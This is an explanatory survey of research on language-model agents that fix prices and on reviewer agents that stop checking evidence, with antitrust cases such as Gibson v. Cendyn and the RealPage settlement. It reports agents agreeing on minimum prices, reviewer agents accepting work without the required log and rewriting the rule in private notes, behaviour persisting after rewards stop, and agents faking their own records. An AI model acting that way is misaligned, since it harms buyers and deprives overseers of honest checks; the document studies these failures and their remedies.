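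In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about 63. Lin and colleagues present one run with GPT-4.1 as representative. In that run, each firm stopped making one of its products, and buyers' gains fell to about 73% of the one-shot level. This corresponds to a price of roughly 69, just below the monopoly price of 70.

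A firm that had dropped a product could have profited from making it again. If the rival was selling 60 units at 70, adding 20 units would have raised the firm's profit for that round from 1,800 to 2,000. Lin and colleagues report that firms never returned to a market they had left, and infer that the agents understood returning would provoke retaliation. GPT-4.1's notes do mention watching for "sudden retaliation" by the competitor.

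A simpler explanation is that the agents followed the prompt, which suggested that making little or none of a product might be profitable, especially when its costs were high. An agent could follow this advice without considering its rival. In its notes from another run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did consider going back into an abandoned market. But costs can't be the whole explanation, because the firms also divided the products in a run where the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

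Dividing the products doesn't always harm buyers as much as it did in that run. Many of the six models divided them, but only a few reduced output at buyers' expense. Specialising also saves money when each firm keeps the product it makes more cheaply. If the firms divide the products completely and charge 70, together they gain about 710 per round, including these savings, while buyers lose about 890.

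### When agents can send messages

All the collusion described so far in this section would be tacit. Agents that can message each other can also make explicit agreements, and they often do so without any suggestion from their users.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes pricing games in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which products each of them would cover. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

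Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. Anthropic describes this as continued collusion, which would now be tacit. Matching prices alone don't establish collusion, because sellers of the same good with the same costs also charge the same price when they compete fully. The test is how far the matched price was above cost. Anthropic reports neither the prices nor the number of runs, so one can't tell how much removing direct communication helped buyers.

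*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on an online forum, describes a simulated exchange with three buyers and three sellers, all language models. In each of eight rounds, the sellers submitted asking prices and the buyers submitted bids, without seeing each other's current offers. Matched pairs traded at the midpoint between the bid and the asking price, so a higher asking price raised the price of the trade. Agents could send messages, and their instructions didn't suggest what to write.

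Sellers used the channel to propose minimum asking prices, urge each other not to undercut, and take turns at the best trades. Grok 4 wrote, "Let's rotate who gets the high bid". In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to the other sellers that they had pushed the trading price from 66 to 83 and should keep asking 85.

Another language model, o3, read the records and scored the agents' conduct for illegality out of 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These percentages are a rough guide at best. They depend on how o3 interpreted the messages, and o3 was also one of the models tested, with a share of 51%. The scores also don't measure how much more buyers paid. The instructions described the agent as purely an execution algorithm and another system as responsible for risk checks, which may have made collusion more likely. The experiment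 didn't test instructions that prohibited price-fixing.

In some games, sellers could message buyers but not other sellers. Claude Opus 4 arranged with a buyer to ask 40 while the buyer bid 64, so they would trade at 52, and repeated this over several rounds. o3 gave that game 9 out of 10. But a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are usually just bargaining. The arrangement counts as collusion only if it breaks a rule of the sealed auction, or if the two gain by shutting out other traders.

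*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 study, examined markets in which buyers and sellers negotiate continuously. Sellers were more likely to collude when they could message each other directly. Their tendency to collude also varied with the model used, oversight, and urgent pressure from authority figures. The study defines collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party, so its results are weak evidence about sellers who only follow each other's public prices.

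### Agents that compete

The same kind of model can produce high or low prices depending on what information it receives. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs in a market where sellers offer identical goods and the cheapest one gets every sale. One design, like Fish and colleagues' agents, reads the full record of both sellers' prices each round and names a price. The other reads a summary of its own results, without the rival's price, once every 25 or 50 rounds. It then assigns probabilities to a range of prices, and ordinary software uses them to pick a price at random each round. This saves money because the language model runs less often.

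Prices stayed high when two full-record agents met, and buyers kept only 15% of the total gains from trade. When two summary agents met, prices fell towards the competitive level and buyers kept 95%.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market like Fish and colleagues' to find out which part of the design mattered, running each version five times. They measured how far prices rose from the one-shot equilibrium (0) towards monopoly (1). Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the agents gave odds instead of a single price. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full record with a summary roughly halved the measure. It fell to 0.13 with the complete summary design at 50-round intervals.

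The agents also discussed the rival in 96–99% of their notes when they had full records and could see its prices, compared with 3–6% when they had summaries and its prices were hidden. The researchers treat the notes as another kind of behaviour, not as a direct view of how the model reached its decision. They cite work reporting that collusive outcomes need not be visible in a model's written reasoning, so the absence of any mention of the rival's reaction would not prove that an agent is competing.

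Hiding prices did not always restore competition. In one run, an agent with the full record faced an agent that received only summaries and couldn't see its rival's price. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were working, and raised its price as its rival did. Sales took place at an average price of 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, compared with a competitive level of about 0.11 and a cap of 0.36.

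When Bichler and colleagues let both agents see each other's prices, the result was even harder to explain by threats. The full-record agent charged the cap in each of the last 100 rounds. Its rival matched it in two-thirds of those rounds and charged slightly less in the rest, taking every sale when it did. The full-record agent never retaliated, so its rival could keep selling this way at nearly the monopoly price. In another run, a full-record agent met a simple program that raised its price after making a sale and lowered it after making none. The agent matched the program's price from the third round on, so both kept selling, and their prices rose together to the cap by round 21. Each result comes from a single run, so neither shows what usually happens.

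Bichler and colleagues avoid calling any of this collusion because of the word's legal meaning, and don't claim that the high prices are equilibria. They also found that firms could have an ordinary competitive reason to use these agents. Over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning algorithms, the summary agent earned 71–72% of the two sellers' combined profit, mainly by undercutting. Buyers kept 72–84% of the gains from trade in those markets, which is much better for them than facing two full-record agents but worse than facing two summary agents.

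In most pricing experiments, researchers assign each seller a program, so the results can't show whether a firm would choose one that colludes. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, model that choice as a separate game. Each firm picks a type of trained program and a rule for how it adapts, and the program then plays against an unfamiliar rival for a limited time. Luo et al. classify programs by how well they cooperate with the partner they trained with and how well they do against the opponent best suited to beat them.

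The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. A program called win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that worked and changes one that didn't. It earns 58.3 with a copy of itself, but only 11.75 against an opponent that exploits it as fully as possible. Tit-for-tat earns about 60 even against its toughest opponent, because that opponent does best by cooperating.

When sellers had equal costs, Luo and colleagues found at least one collusive equilibrium with each kind of program they tested, including language models. Firms could therefore rationally choose agents that collude, though, as with the folk theorem, this doesn't mean that they will. Collusion among Q-learners weakened when the programs had less time to interact, and it fell substantially when the sellers' costs differed and each firm could choose its program strategically. Calvano and colleagues had found that collusion survived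 unequal costs, but they gave both sellers the same kind of program. Language-model agents that received a more collusive history before the game tended to keep colluding, or to start again after a rival had taken advantage of them.

### From experiments to real markets

The experiments leave out much of what real sellers deal with, such as new competitors, changing costs and managers who override the software. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they tested only one length of game. Some omissions could make collusion easier and others harder, so we can't assume that real sellers' prices would rise by the same amount.

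Using the same model for every seller is another limitation. Two copies that read nearly the same record may choose similar high prices because they process it in the same way, without either one responding to the other. Anthropic makes the related point that normal competition can disappear when agents all act alike. Using the same model is a reason to doubt that the agents have an understanding with each other, but it doesn't make the result unrealistic, because many firms could buy the same model. Fish and colleagues point out that firms could also use the same ready-made prompt from an online store. In follow-up work, Fish and colleagues found that Claude and Gemini models also tend to charge high prices, though to varying degrees.

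The researchers told the agents to maximise profit, as a real seller probably would. But a few words in the prompt changed the outcome in both the pricing and auction experiments, and nobody knows which words firms will use. The percentages from these studies are therefore not estimates of how often deployed agents would collude.

Language models are also trained on economics textbooks and research papers, which may describe the same market used in the experiment, so they could be repeating an answer they have already seen. Fish and colleagues withheld the demand formula and varied the currency scale, and Lin and colleagues chose their own numbers, partly to make memorised answers less likely. Neither precaution stops a model from recognising competition between two sellers. Buyers pay the same high price wherever the agent learned the behaviour, but an agent that copies a textbook in a simulation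 might act differently with a real shop's messy sales data. Fish and colleagues also worry that future models may learn to collude from published antitrust cases and from papers like theirs.

Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace in China, have adopted generative-AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That study covers AI pricing in general, not only language models. Markups can rise because software is better at judging what each customer will pay, even if rivals don't influence each other.

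These examples show that firms are adopting the technology, but not that their agents collude. The German petrol stations adopted their software before language-model agents were available. To make a similar comparison between markets with one adopter and markets with two, researchers would need records of which sellers use language-model agents and when they started.

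## Why is it unsafe to reward agents for agreeing?

Each pricing agent in these experiments pursued its own seller's profit. A designer who wanted agents to work well together might instead reward them for agreeing or for their performance as a group, since both are easy to measure. But neither reward depends on how the agents' behavior affects outsiders.

Suppose the designer pays both sellers a bonus whenever their prices match. The sellers earn it at the competitive price of 20, at the monopoly price of 60, and at 80, which is worse than 60 for both buyers and sellers. The bonus gives them no reason to prefer any of these prices. They will charge 60 if the designer rewards joint profit, or 20 if the reward also counts what buyers gain.

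| What the designer rewards | Both charge 20 | Both charge 60 | Both charge 80 | Price it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching prices | Full bonus | Full bonus | Full bonus | None |
| Sellers' joint profit | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 60 |
| Joint profit plus buyers' gain | 3,200 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 20 |

Rewarding sellers for their joint profit makes the high price easier to sustain than it was when they competed. A seller that cuts its price from 60 to 59 still takes the whole market, but their joint profit falls from 1,600 to 1,599, so neither has a reason to undercut. They would charge 60 even in a single round, with no threat of punishment.

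Giving buyers' gains less weight than profit solves only part of the problem. If they get half the weight, the price that maximizes the reward is about 47, still two-thirds of the way from 20 to 60. The designer also has to estimate what the good is worth to buyers, which the sellers' records of prices and sales show only indirectly.

### Two reviewers who always accept

Suppose two agents each accept or reject the same pieces of work, and each earns a point whenever their verdicts match. Suppose also that each agent, if it looks carefully, reaches the right verdict 90% of the time, independently of the other. When both report honestly, they are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of the work. When both say "accept" without looking, they agree on all of it. They earn more points for less effort, and the person relying on the reviews learns nothing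 from them.

Honest reviewing is also an equilibrium here, because a reviewer who always accepts while the other reports honestly will match the other's report only 74% of the time. But an honest pair would do better if both reviewers switched to always accepting.

If faults are rarer, honest reporting is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose 95% of the work is good. A reviewer who sees a fault has then probably made a mistake, and the other reviewer has only a 36% chance of seeing one too. The first reviewer is therefore more likely to match the other's verdict by saying "accept". With two equally accurate reviewers, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the share of faulty work is at least as large as their error rate, which is 10% in this example. The reward is therefore least effective when nearly all the work is good, even though a reviewer's main use in that case is to catch the rare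 fault.

### Subtracting the agreement that means nothing

Websites that pay crowds of people to label images have the same problem, and so do online courses in which students grade each other. Nobody has the right answers, so the organiser can compare each verdict only with other people's. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a way to stop paying for empty agreement:

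reward = agreement on the shared task − agreement to be expected anyway.

The second term comes from the reviewers' verdicts on other tasks, which they did not share. If the first reviewer accepts a share *x* of its other tasks and the second accepts a share *y*, two unrelated verdicts would match with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). In the simplest version, the reviewers gain a point if they agree on the shared task and lose a point if the first reviewer's verdict on one unshared task matches the second reviewer's verdict on another.

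With the figures from the first example, honest reviewers each accept 74% of the work. Two of them would agree on unrelated tasks with probability 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.62, and they agree on the same task 82% of the time. Their average reward is the difference, about 0.20. Reviewers who always accept agree every time, but they would also agree on any two unrelated tasks, so their reward is 1 − 1 = 0.

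| What the two reviewers do | Agreement on the shared task | Expected anyway | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look and report honestly | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Always accept | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Accept 80% at random | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| One is honest, one always accepts | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Look and report the opposite | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Accept if the file has an even number of lines | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

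Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that careful, honest reviewing is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium in their model gives the reviewers a larger reward. The organiser can multiply all the rewards by a factor large enough to outweigh the effort of reviewing carefully.

The last two rows show that, even with the repair, reviewers who look carefully and then both report the opposite earn exactly as much as honest ones. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that, for a large class of such scoring rules, telling the truth can never earn strictly more than agreeing to swap the labels. Dasgupta and Ghosh's remedy is to have some chance, however small, that a trusted reviewer who is right more than half the time also judges each task. Honest reviewing is then essentially the only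 equilibrium.

The final row is more worrying because the two reviewers earn more than twice as much as honest reviewers without reading the work. They accept every file with an even number of lines, so they always agree, but their expected agreement is only 0.50 because about half of all files qualify. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that reviewers don't know who else is judging a task and so can't agree on such a rule, but two agents that meet repeatedly and exchange messages could. Two copies of one model might even settle on the same irrelevant feature without exchanging messages.

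*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) gives a general version of this result. When agents can observe more than one thing about an object, no universal rule based on comparing reports can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium they all like best. The paper also proves that an organiser with access to the right answers needs fewer checks if the rule only compares some reports with the truth than if it also compares reviewers with each other. Comparing reviewers requires more checks because the rewards then also have to draw agents away from their most attractive empty agreement.

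Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale they had in mind. But their guarantee covers reviewers who cannot coordinate, while the later paper requires honesty to hold up against the most tempting coordination available. It is safer to assume that agents that keep dealing with each other can coordinate.

Rare faults weaken the incentive to review honestly, even when reviewers don't coordinate. If 99% of the work is good, the average reward for honest reviewing falls from 0.20 to about 0.013, so the organiser has to multiply payments by about sixteen to keep the same incentive. Reviewers also see more than "good" or "bad". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models what a reviewer sees as a number and its verdict as whether that number passes a cut-off, and finds that only some cut-offs are equilibria. A careful reviewer may therefore have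 a reason to apply a different standard from the one in its instructions.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers also reward agreement when they train language models. Without an answer key, they can have a model answer each question several times and reward every answer that matches the most common one. The attempts are then rewarded for agreeing with each other, like the two reviewers, except that they all come from one model.

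*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single question, this reward pushes the model towards always giving its most likely answer, whether or not it is right. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried the method on small Qwen and Llama models, and only the versions specialised in mathematics improved, although a general Qwen model got better at science questions for a while. It collapsed after 500 training steps as it converged on a single output, which maximised agreement. A Llama model that had failed did benefit when the researchers first trained it on more mathematics and on worked examples of reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes safeguards that intervene before a wrong majority answer becomes entrenched, but notes that the reward still comes from the model's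 own answers.

There is good evidence against this concern. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, point out that each training step combines updates from hundreds of questions, so a wrong majority on one question does little damage unless the wrong answers to many questions push the model in the same direction. They compared the direction in which training on majority votes would change a model with the direction in which training on correct answers would change it. After correcting for sampling noise, they could not distinguish the two in any of the five models they measured.

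They also corrupted correct labels on purpose and found that the effect depended on whether the errors had something in common. They compared the resulting change with the right direction on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means an unrelated one. Flipping 20% of the labels at random left the score at about 1, but flipping 20% by a rule based on the length of the response reduced it to 0.29. When the rule flipped 30%, the change pointed slightly against the right direction.

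Even so, training with correct answers worked better than training with majority voting in Wilson and colleagues' short runs on one model. The accuracy of the majority answer on a mathematics test rose from 74.7% to 84.5% with correct answers, but only to 77.2% with majority voting. The gain from majority voting also depends on errors that differ from question to question. Reviewers who accept everything make the same error on every faulty piece of work, and two reviewers built on one model may overlook the same kinds of fault. Adding more such reviewers would raise confidence without improving the check.

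### Reviewers that stop waiting for the evidence

A reward can lead agents to agree even when it isn't given for agreement. In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of language-model agents check each other's work over ten episodes. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up and re-analyses the experiment's public records.

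In each episode, each agent did its own task, such as checking whether a piece of code had a bug. The two then exchanged messages, and each accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule was to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. The logs were usually 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages could carry only about 1,000 in total, so neither agent ever received a complete log and the rule always required them to reject. Afterwards the agents learned whether their verdicts had been correct, and each wrote itself a private note, which it kept along with its memory of earlier episodes.

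An agent earned 10 points if it judged the other agent's work correctly, and another 10 if the other agent judged its work correctly. Two agents that accepted each other's faulty work agreed but earned nothing. The agents were rewarded for being right, which sounds like the proper goal for a reviewer.

Shi and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted without the log. Across ten models, 93.6% of interactions had at least one collusive episode. The share of episodes that were collusive varied much more between models. On ten task sequences that Luo, Fu and colleagues scored for every model, it ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 82%.

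Accepting the other agent's work unseen earns more points on average than rejecting it whenever that agent is right more than half the time. If the work is correct with probability *p*, accepting it earns an average of 10*p* points for that verdict, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). The Qwen model that Luo, Fu and colleagues studied solved about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earned an average of about 8.7 points, and rejecting, as the rule required, earned about 1.3.

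In price-fixing, a seller who doesn't undercut the others gives up profit today for the sake of later rounds. Here, accepting earns an agent a higher score immediately, whatever the other agent does, so neither needs a promise or a threat from its partner. Repetition matters because it gives the agents time to learn. They reject at first, as the rule requires, and then learn from their scores that most of those verdicts were wrong.

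Of 100 Qwen3.6 agents, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted work without the log. A Qwen3.6 agent that had been rejecting such work switched to accepting it in the next episode 64% of the time after a note relaxing the rule and 11% of the time after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97% and 0%. These figures don't prove that writing the note caused the switch, since an agent might have been writing down what it had already decided.

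The models evidently differ in how strongly a rule influences them when breaking it would raise their scores. Competence alone doesn't explain the differences between them. Gemma 4 31B solved 86% of its tasks and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 83.5%, so Gemma's agents had slightly more to gain from accepting, yet they accepted far less often.

### Paying for evidence

The obvious correction is to make accepting faulty work expensive. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1, an incorrect one costs 1, and accepting faulty work costs a further λ. Without the log, the average rewards are

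accept: *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + λ)  
reject: (1 − *p*) − *p*

Rejecting is better only if λ is greater than (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.87, the extra penalty has to be more than about 11 times the reward for a correct verdict. It has to be more than 36 times the reward if the other agent is right 95% of the time, and 196 times if it is right 99% of the time. A designer would have to keep raising the penalty as the agents improved, and would need to know how often they were right in order to set it.

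Luo, Fu and colleagues therefore trained agents with a reward that doesn't depend on *p*. If the complete log has arrived, a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns −1. If it hasn't, rejecting earns 0 and accepting earns −1, even when the work is good. An ordinary program searches the messages for the log's text to check whether it arrived. Without the log, rejecting is always better, but an agent that rejects everything gives up the chance to earn 1 by obtaining the log and giving a correct verdict.

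During training, the agents still saw the original points and the same discouraging feedback. The new reward affected only how training adjusted the model. It also applied to the steps leading up to a verdict, so a private note received the same reward as the agent's next verdict. The researchers separately rewarded the agents for doing their own tasks correctly. In a shorter run without this separate reward, the share of tasks solved fell from 85.8% before training to 80.8%.

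The training used Qwen3.6-27B and 192 interactions of six episodes each. Luo, Fu and colleagues then tested the model over ten episodes on ten task sequences that it had not seen. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. When a trained agent had an untrained partner, it accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner kept accepting about as often as before.

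The trained agents kept rejecting, so the feedback contradicted them more than three times as often as it had contradicted the untrained agents, but they were less likely to give in each time. After such feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. When they wrote such a note, they acted on it at the next verdict 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training.

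Following this rule leads agents to reject more good work. The paper's figures imply that untrained agents rejected good work in about 25% of their verdicts and trained agents in about 82%, while the share of verdicts that accepted faulty work fell from 10.5% to 0.5%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much damage faulty work does, which whoever wrote the rule has to judge. When agents could send complete logs, the trained model accepted 92% of the work whose log arrived, the same as before training, so it had not simply learned to reject work.

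The results come from only ten test sequences, in one environment with one model. The training carried over to a reworded rule and to shorter and longer messages, but nobody has shown that it carries over to a different kind of rule. The method also needs evidence that a program can recognise and that the agents can't forge. Luo, Fu and colleagues note that OpenAI test agents that coordinated an intrusion into another company's systems in July 2026 had faked entries in their own records.

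### After the reward stops

An operator who finds that reviewers have stopped checking might withdraw the reward or replace one of the agents. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tested these responses in a version of the same game that had only code-checking tasks and even less room for messages. Pairs of agents from three models played until both agents had twice accepted work without checking the log. Cahyono saved 15 of these histories for each model, then resumed each one several times with a different change. Because every change was applied to the same histories, their effects can be compared more directly than usual.

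The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
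| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted without the log, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour. Once it had started, most pairs continued without the reward, even after reading that rewards had ended and that the rule still applied.

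The agents mostly kept accepting without the log even after a 10-point penalty reversed the incentive. With the penalty, accepting without the log earns an average of 10*p* − 10 points, which is negative if the partner is ever wrong, while rejecting never loses points. The agents had only four episodes to notice the change, though, and more time might have made a difference. An audit message naming the violation worked on GPT-6-Luna but had much less effect on the other two models.

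The behaviour persisted from one episode to the next through the agents' memory. Deleting all of that memory restored obedience in every case, but deleting one part often did not, and the part that mattered differed between models. Deleting the private notes made little difference, even though Shi and colleagues' records show that nearly every agent had written such notes before its first acceptance. By the time the notes were deleted, the agents could find the same lesson in their past messages and in the reasons they had given for earlier verdicts.

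When the reward was off, replacing one agent ended joint acceptance because the newcomer always rejected. The remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. When the reward was on, newcomers learned to accept too. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted together at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15. New DeepSeek pairs began accepting together so quickly that an experienced partner could not speed them up. Joint acceptance also returned when the newcomer was a different model.

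Cahyono contrasts these agents with Q-learners, which tend to stop colluding when they meet a new rival because each has adapted to the rival it trained with. The language-model agents had learned that a summary was enough to satisfy the rule, and they could apply that with any partner.

The change that worked best was fixing the communication channel so that agents could send complete logs. With this change in place, Cahyono deliberately made one agent's work faulty. The experienced agents accepted it in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini, while agents with no memory never accepted it.

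These rates probably overstate how persistent the behaviour is in general, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes. Persistence also varied with the task. In a small follow-up, joint acceptance fell to 1 episode in 25 when GPT-6-Luna agents searching databases were told that the reward had stopped.

### Is "collusion" the right word?

One can object that these agents did nothing sinister. They could follow their rule only by rejecting everything, most of the work they rejected was good, and they kept losing points for rejecting it. A sensible human employee might also start accepting summaries. Cahyono agrees that accepting a summary was "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed", and objects only that the behaviour persisted.

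Cahyono's further tests on GPT-6-Luna support a mild interpretation. In 60 cases, an auditor asked agents with a history of joint acceptance whether the log had arrived. They had just accepted work without it in 50 cases, but they truthfully said no in all 60, although this lost their partner points. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour in return for an earlier one, the agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases. The card-game partners, by contrast, traded favours and promised not to challenge each other.

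The behaviour also fails Harrington's test, since no agent rewarded a partner for keeping to an arrangement or punished one for breaking it. Pairs made an explicit agreement in only 5 of the 15 Gemini histories, 4 of the DeepSeek ones and none of the GPT-6-Luna ones. One Gemini agent, for example, proposed that they "agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". "Collusion" is a fair word for what these pairs did. In the other pairs, both agents had learned to ignore the same rule, and it is doubtful whether they were cooperating at all.

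The label makes little difference to the person relying on the reviews. In the untrained Qwen model's verdicts, 14.5% of the work that reviewers accepted was faulty, compared with 13% of all the work, so their approval carried no useful information. Agents would also have less excuse for breaking a more realistic rule, one they could satisfy with some effort. Luo, Fu and colleagues tested such a rule too, with messages long enough to hold the complete log. Even then, 35% of the untrained model's verdicts accepted work that lacked the complete log, according to a check that ignored differences in formatting.

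## How do courts and auditors decide whether agents have colluded?

An operator who finds two reviewers approving everything can replace them without proving anything. A court, however, can punish two sellers only if it finds that they broke a rule, and the main rule in competition law concerns agreements rather than prices.

### Following a rival is usually lawful

Two petrol stations on opposite corners can see each other's prices. If each matches the other's increases for years, drivers pay more, but neither station has broken Section 1 of the Sherman Act as long as each decided alone. American courts infer an agreement from parallel prices only when other evidence supports it, such as messages between the firms or a price rise that would have made no sense for a firm acting by itself.

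European Union law is slightly broader. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits both agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. For example, one seller might tell its rivals what it plans to charge next month, and they might set their own prices accordingly without replying. But the EU's Court of Justice lets firms adapt intelligently to what their rivals do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the court held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

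Using software makes little legal difference when people have made the agreement themselves, as the poster sellers in *Topkins* did. A firm also cannot easily blame its program. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which do not bind the courts, treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee, for whose conduct the firm is responsible.

People can also join an arrangement by staying silent. In *Eturas*, a Lithuanian case, the operator of an online booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a 3% cap on discounts, then changed the software to apply it. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that courts could presume an agency took part if the agency knew of the message and did not distance itself, for instance by objecting. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

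Agents that message each other raise a harder problem, because they can reach an agreement that nobody at either firm knows about. In Anthropic's pricing games, for example, agents agreed on minimum prices in writing. A court would have to decide whether the firms themselves had agreed, which would be simple if human managers had written the messages. The European guidance points towards holding the firms responsible, but the main American cases so far concern software that people chose to use, not agents that reached their own agreement.

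Separate programs that exchange no messages and learn to charge high prices from public data are the most likely to escape a finding of collusion. They resemble the two petrol stations, except that no person decided to follow a competitor's prices.

### When competitors share a pricing provider

An intermediate case is competitors that buy pricing advice from the same company. Lawyers compare this to a wheel in which the provider is the hub, its contracts are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors themselves would be the rim. If the competitors have such an agreement, the arrangement is ordinary price-fixing, which American courts treat as unlawful per se, meaning that nobody has to prove it did harm. Otherwise, courts usually apply the rule of reason, examining whether the contracts harmed competition.

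In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued several Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same software for recommending room prices. According to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing*, the guests claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, and that their separate licences had together raised prices. A trial court dismissed both claims. On appeal, the guests dropped the first claim and so no longer alleged an agreement among the hotels.

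The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled against the plaintiffs in August 2025. The court accepted that hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law by agreeing among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations (FindLaw, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*). But it found that neither the terms of the licences nor the way they operated restrained competition (MLex, *Las Vegas hotels, Cendyn get dismissal of US price-fixing claims affirmed*, 2025). The fact that prices rose after several competitors chose the same supplier was not enough even to begin a rule-of-reason inquiry. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*, 2026).

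The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* argues that the panel's ruling exempts a whole class of agreements from the usual inquiry. Federal competition agencies had also urged courts to take a broader view. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), they argued that a provider can invite competitors to act together and that each competitor can accept by signing up. On this view, competitors can break the law without ever speaking to each other, and even if they don't always charge the recommended price.

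### The RealPage settlement

The Justice Department took this approach in its case against RealPage, the largest American provider of software that recommends apartment rents. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) summarises its allegations that landlords agreed to share private data through the software and to use the software to align their prices. The department also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

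The data included signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. A landlord who advertises an apartment at 2,000 dollars a month but rents it out for 1,800 would normally hide the discount from rivals, and Stigler thought such secret discounts undid cartels. The software, however, could use the rent actually agreed. It also had rules, called guardrails, that overrode its ordinary calculations and, according to the department, tended to push rents up.

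Under the settlement, RealPage may not, with narrow exceptions, use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. It may train its models on private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from a lease still in force. Landlords must remain free to reject a recommendation, and any limit on price changes must be as strict for increases as for decreases. RealPage may no longer survey landlords by phone or email for private data, or host discussions of pricing strategy among them. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend this by up to 18 months.

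A federal judge approved RealPage's deal with the U.S. Department of Justice in May 2026, according to *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026). In a July filing, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as entered. The judgment sets no precedent on what counts as an agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) states that there was no trial, finding or admission. RealPage pays no damages under the deal, Newsday reported. One critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the deal gave algorithmic price-fixing "a green light".

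States that joined the federal suit say that the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage doesn't end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In October 2026, a judge in Tennessee approved settlements worth about $360 million between renters and dozens of landlords (Monterose, 2026, *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*).

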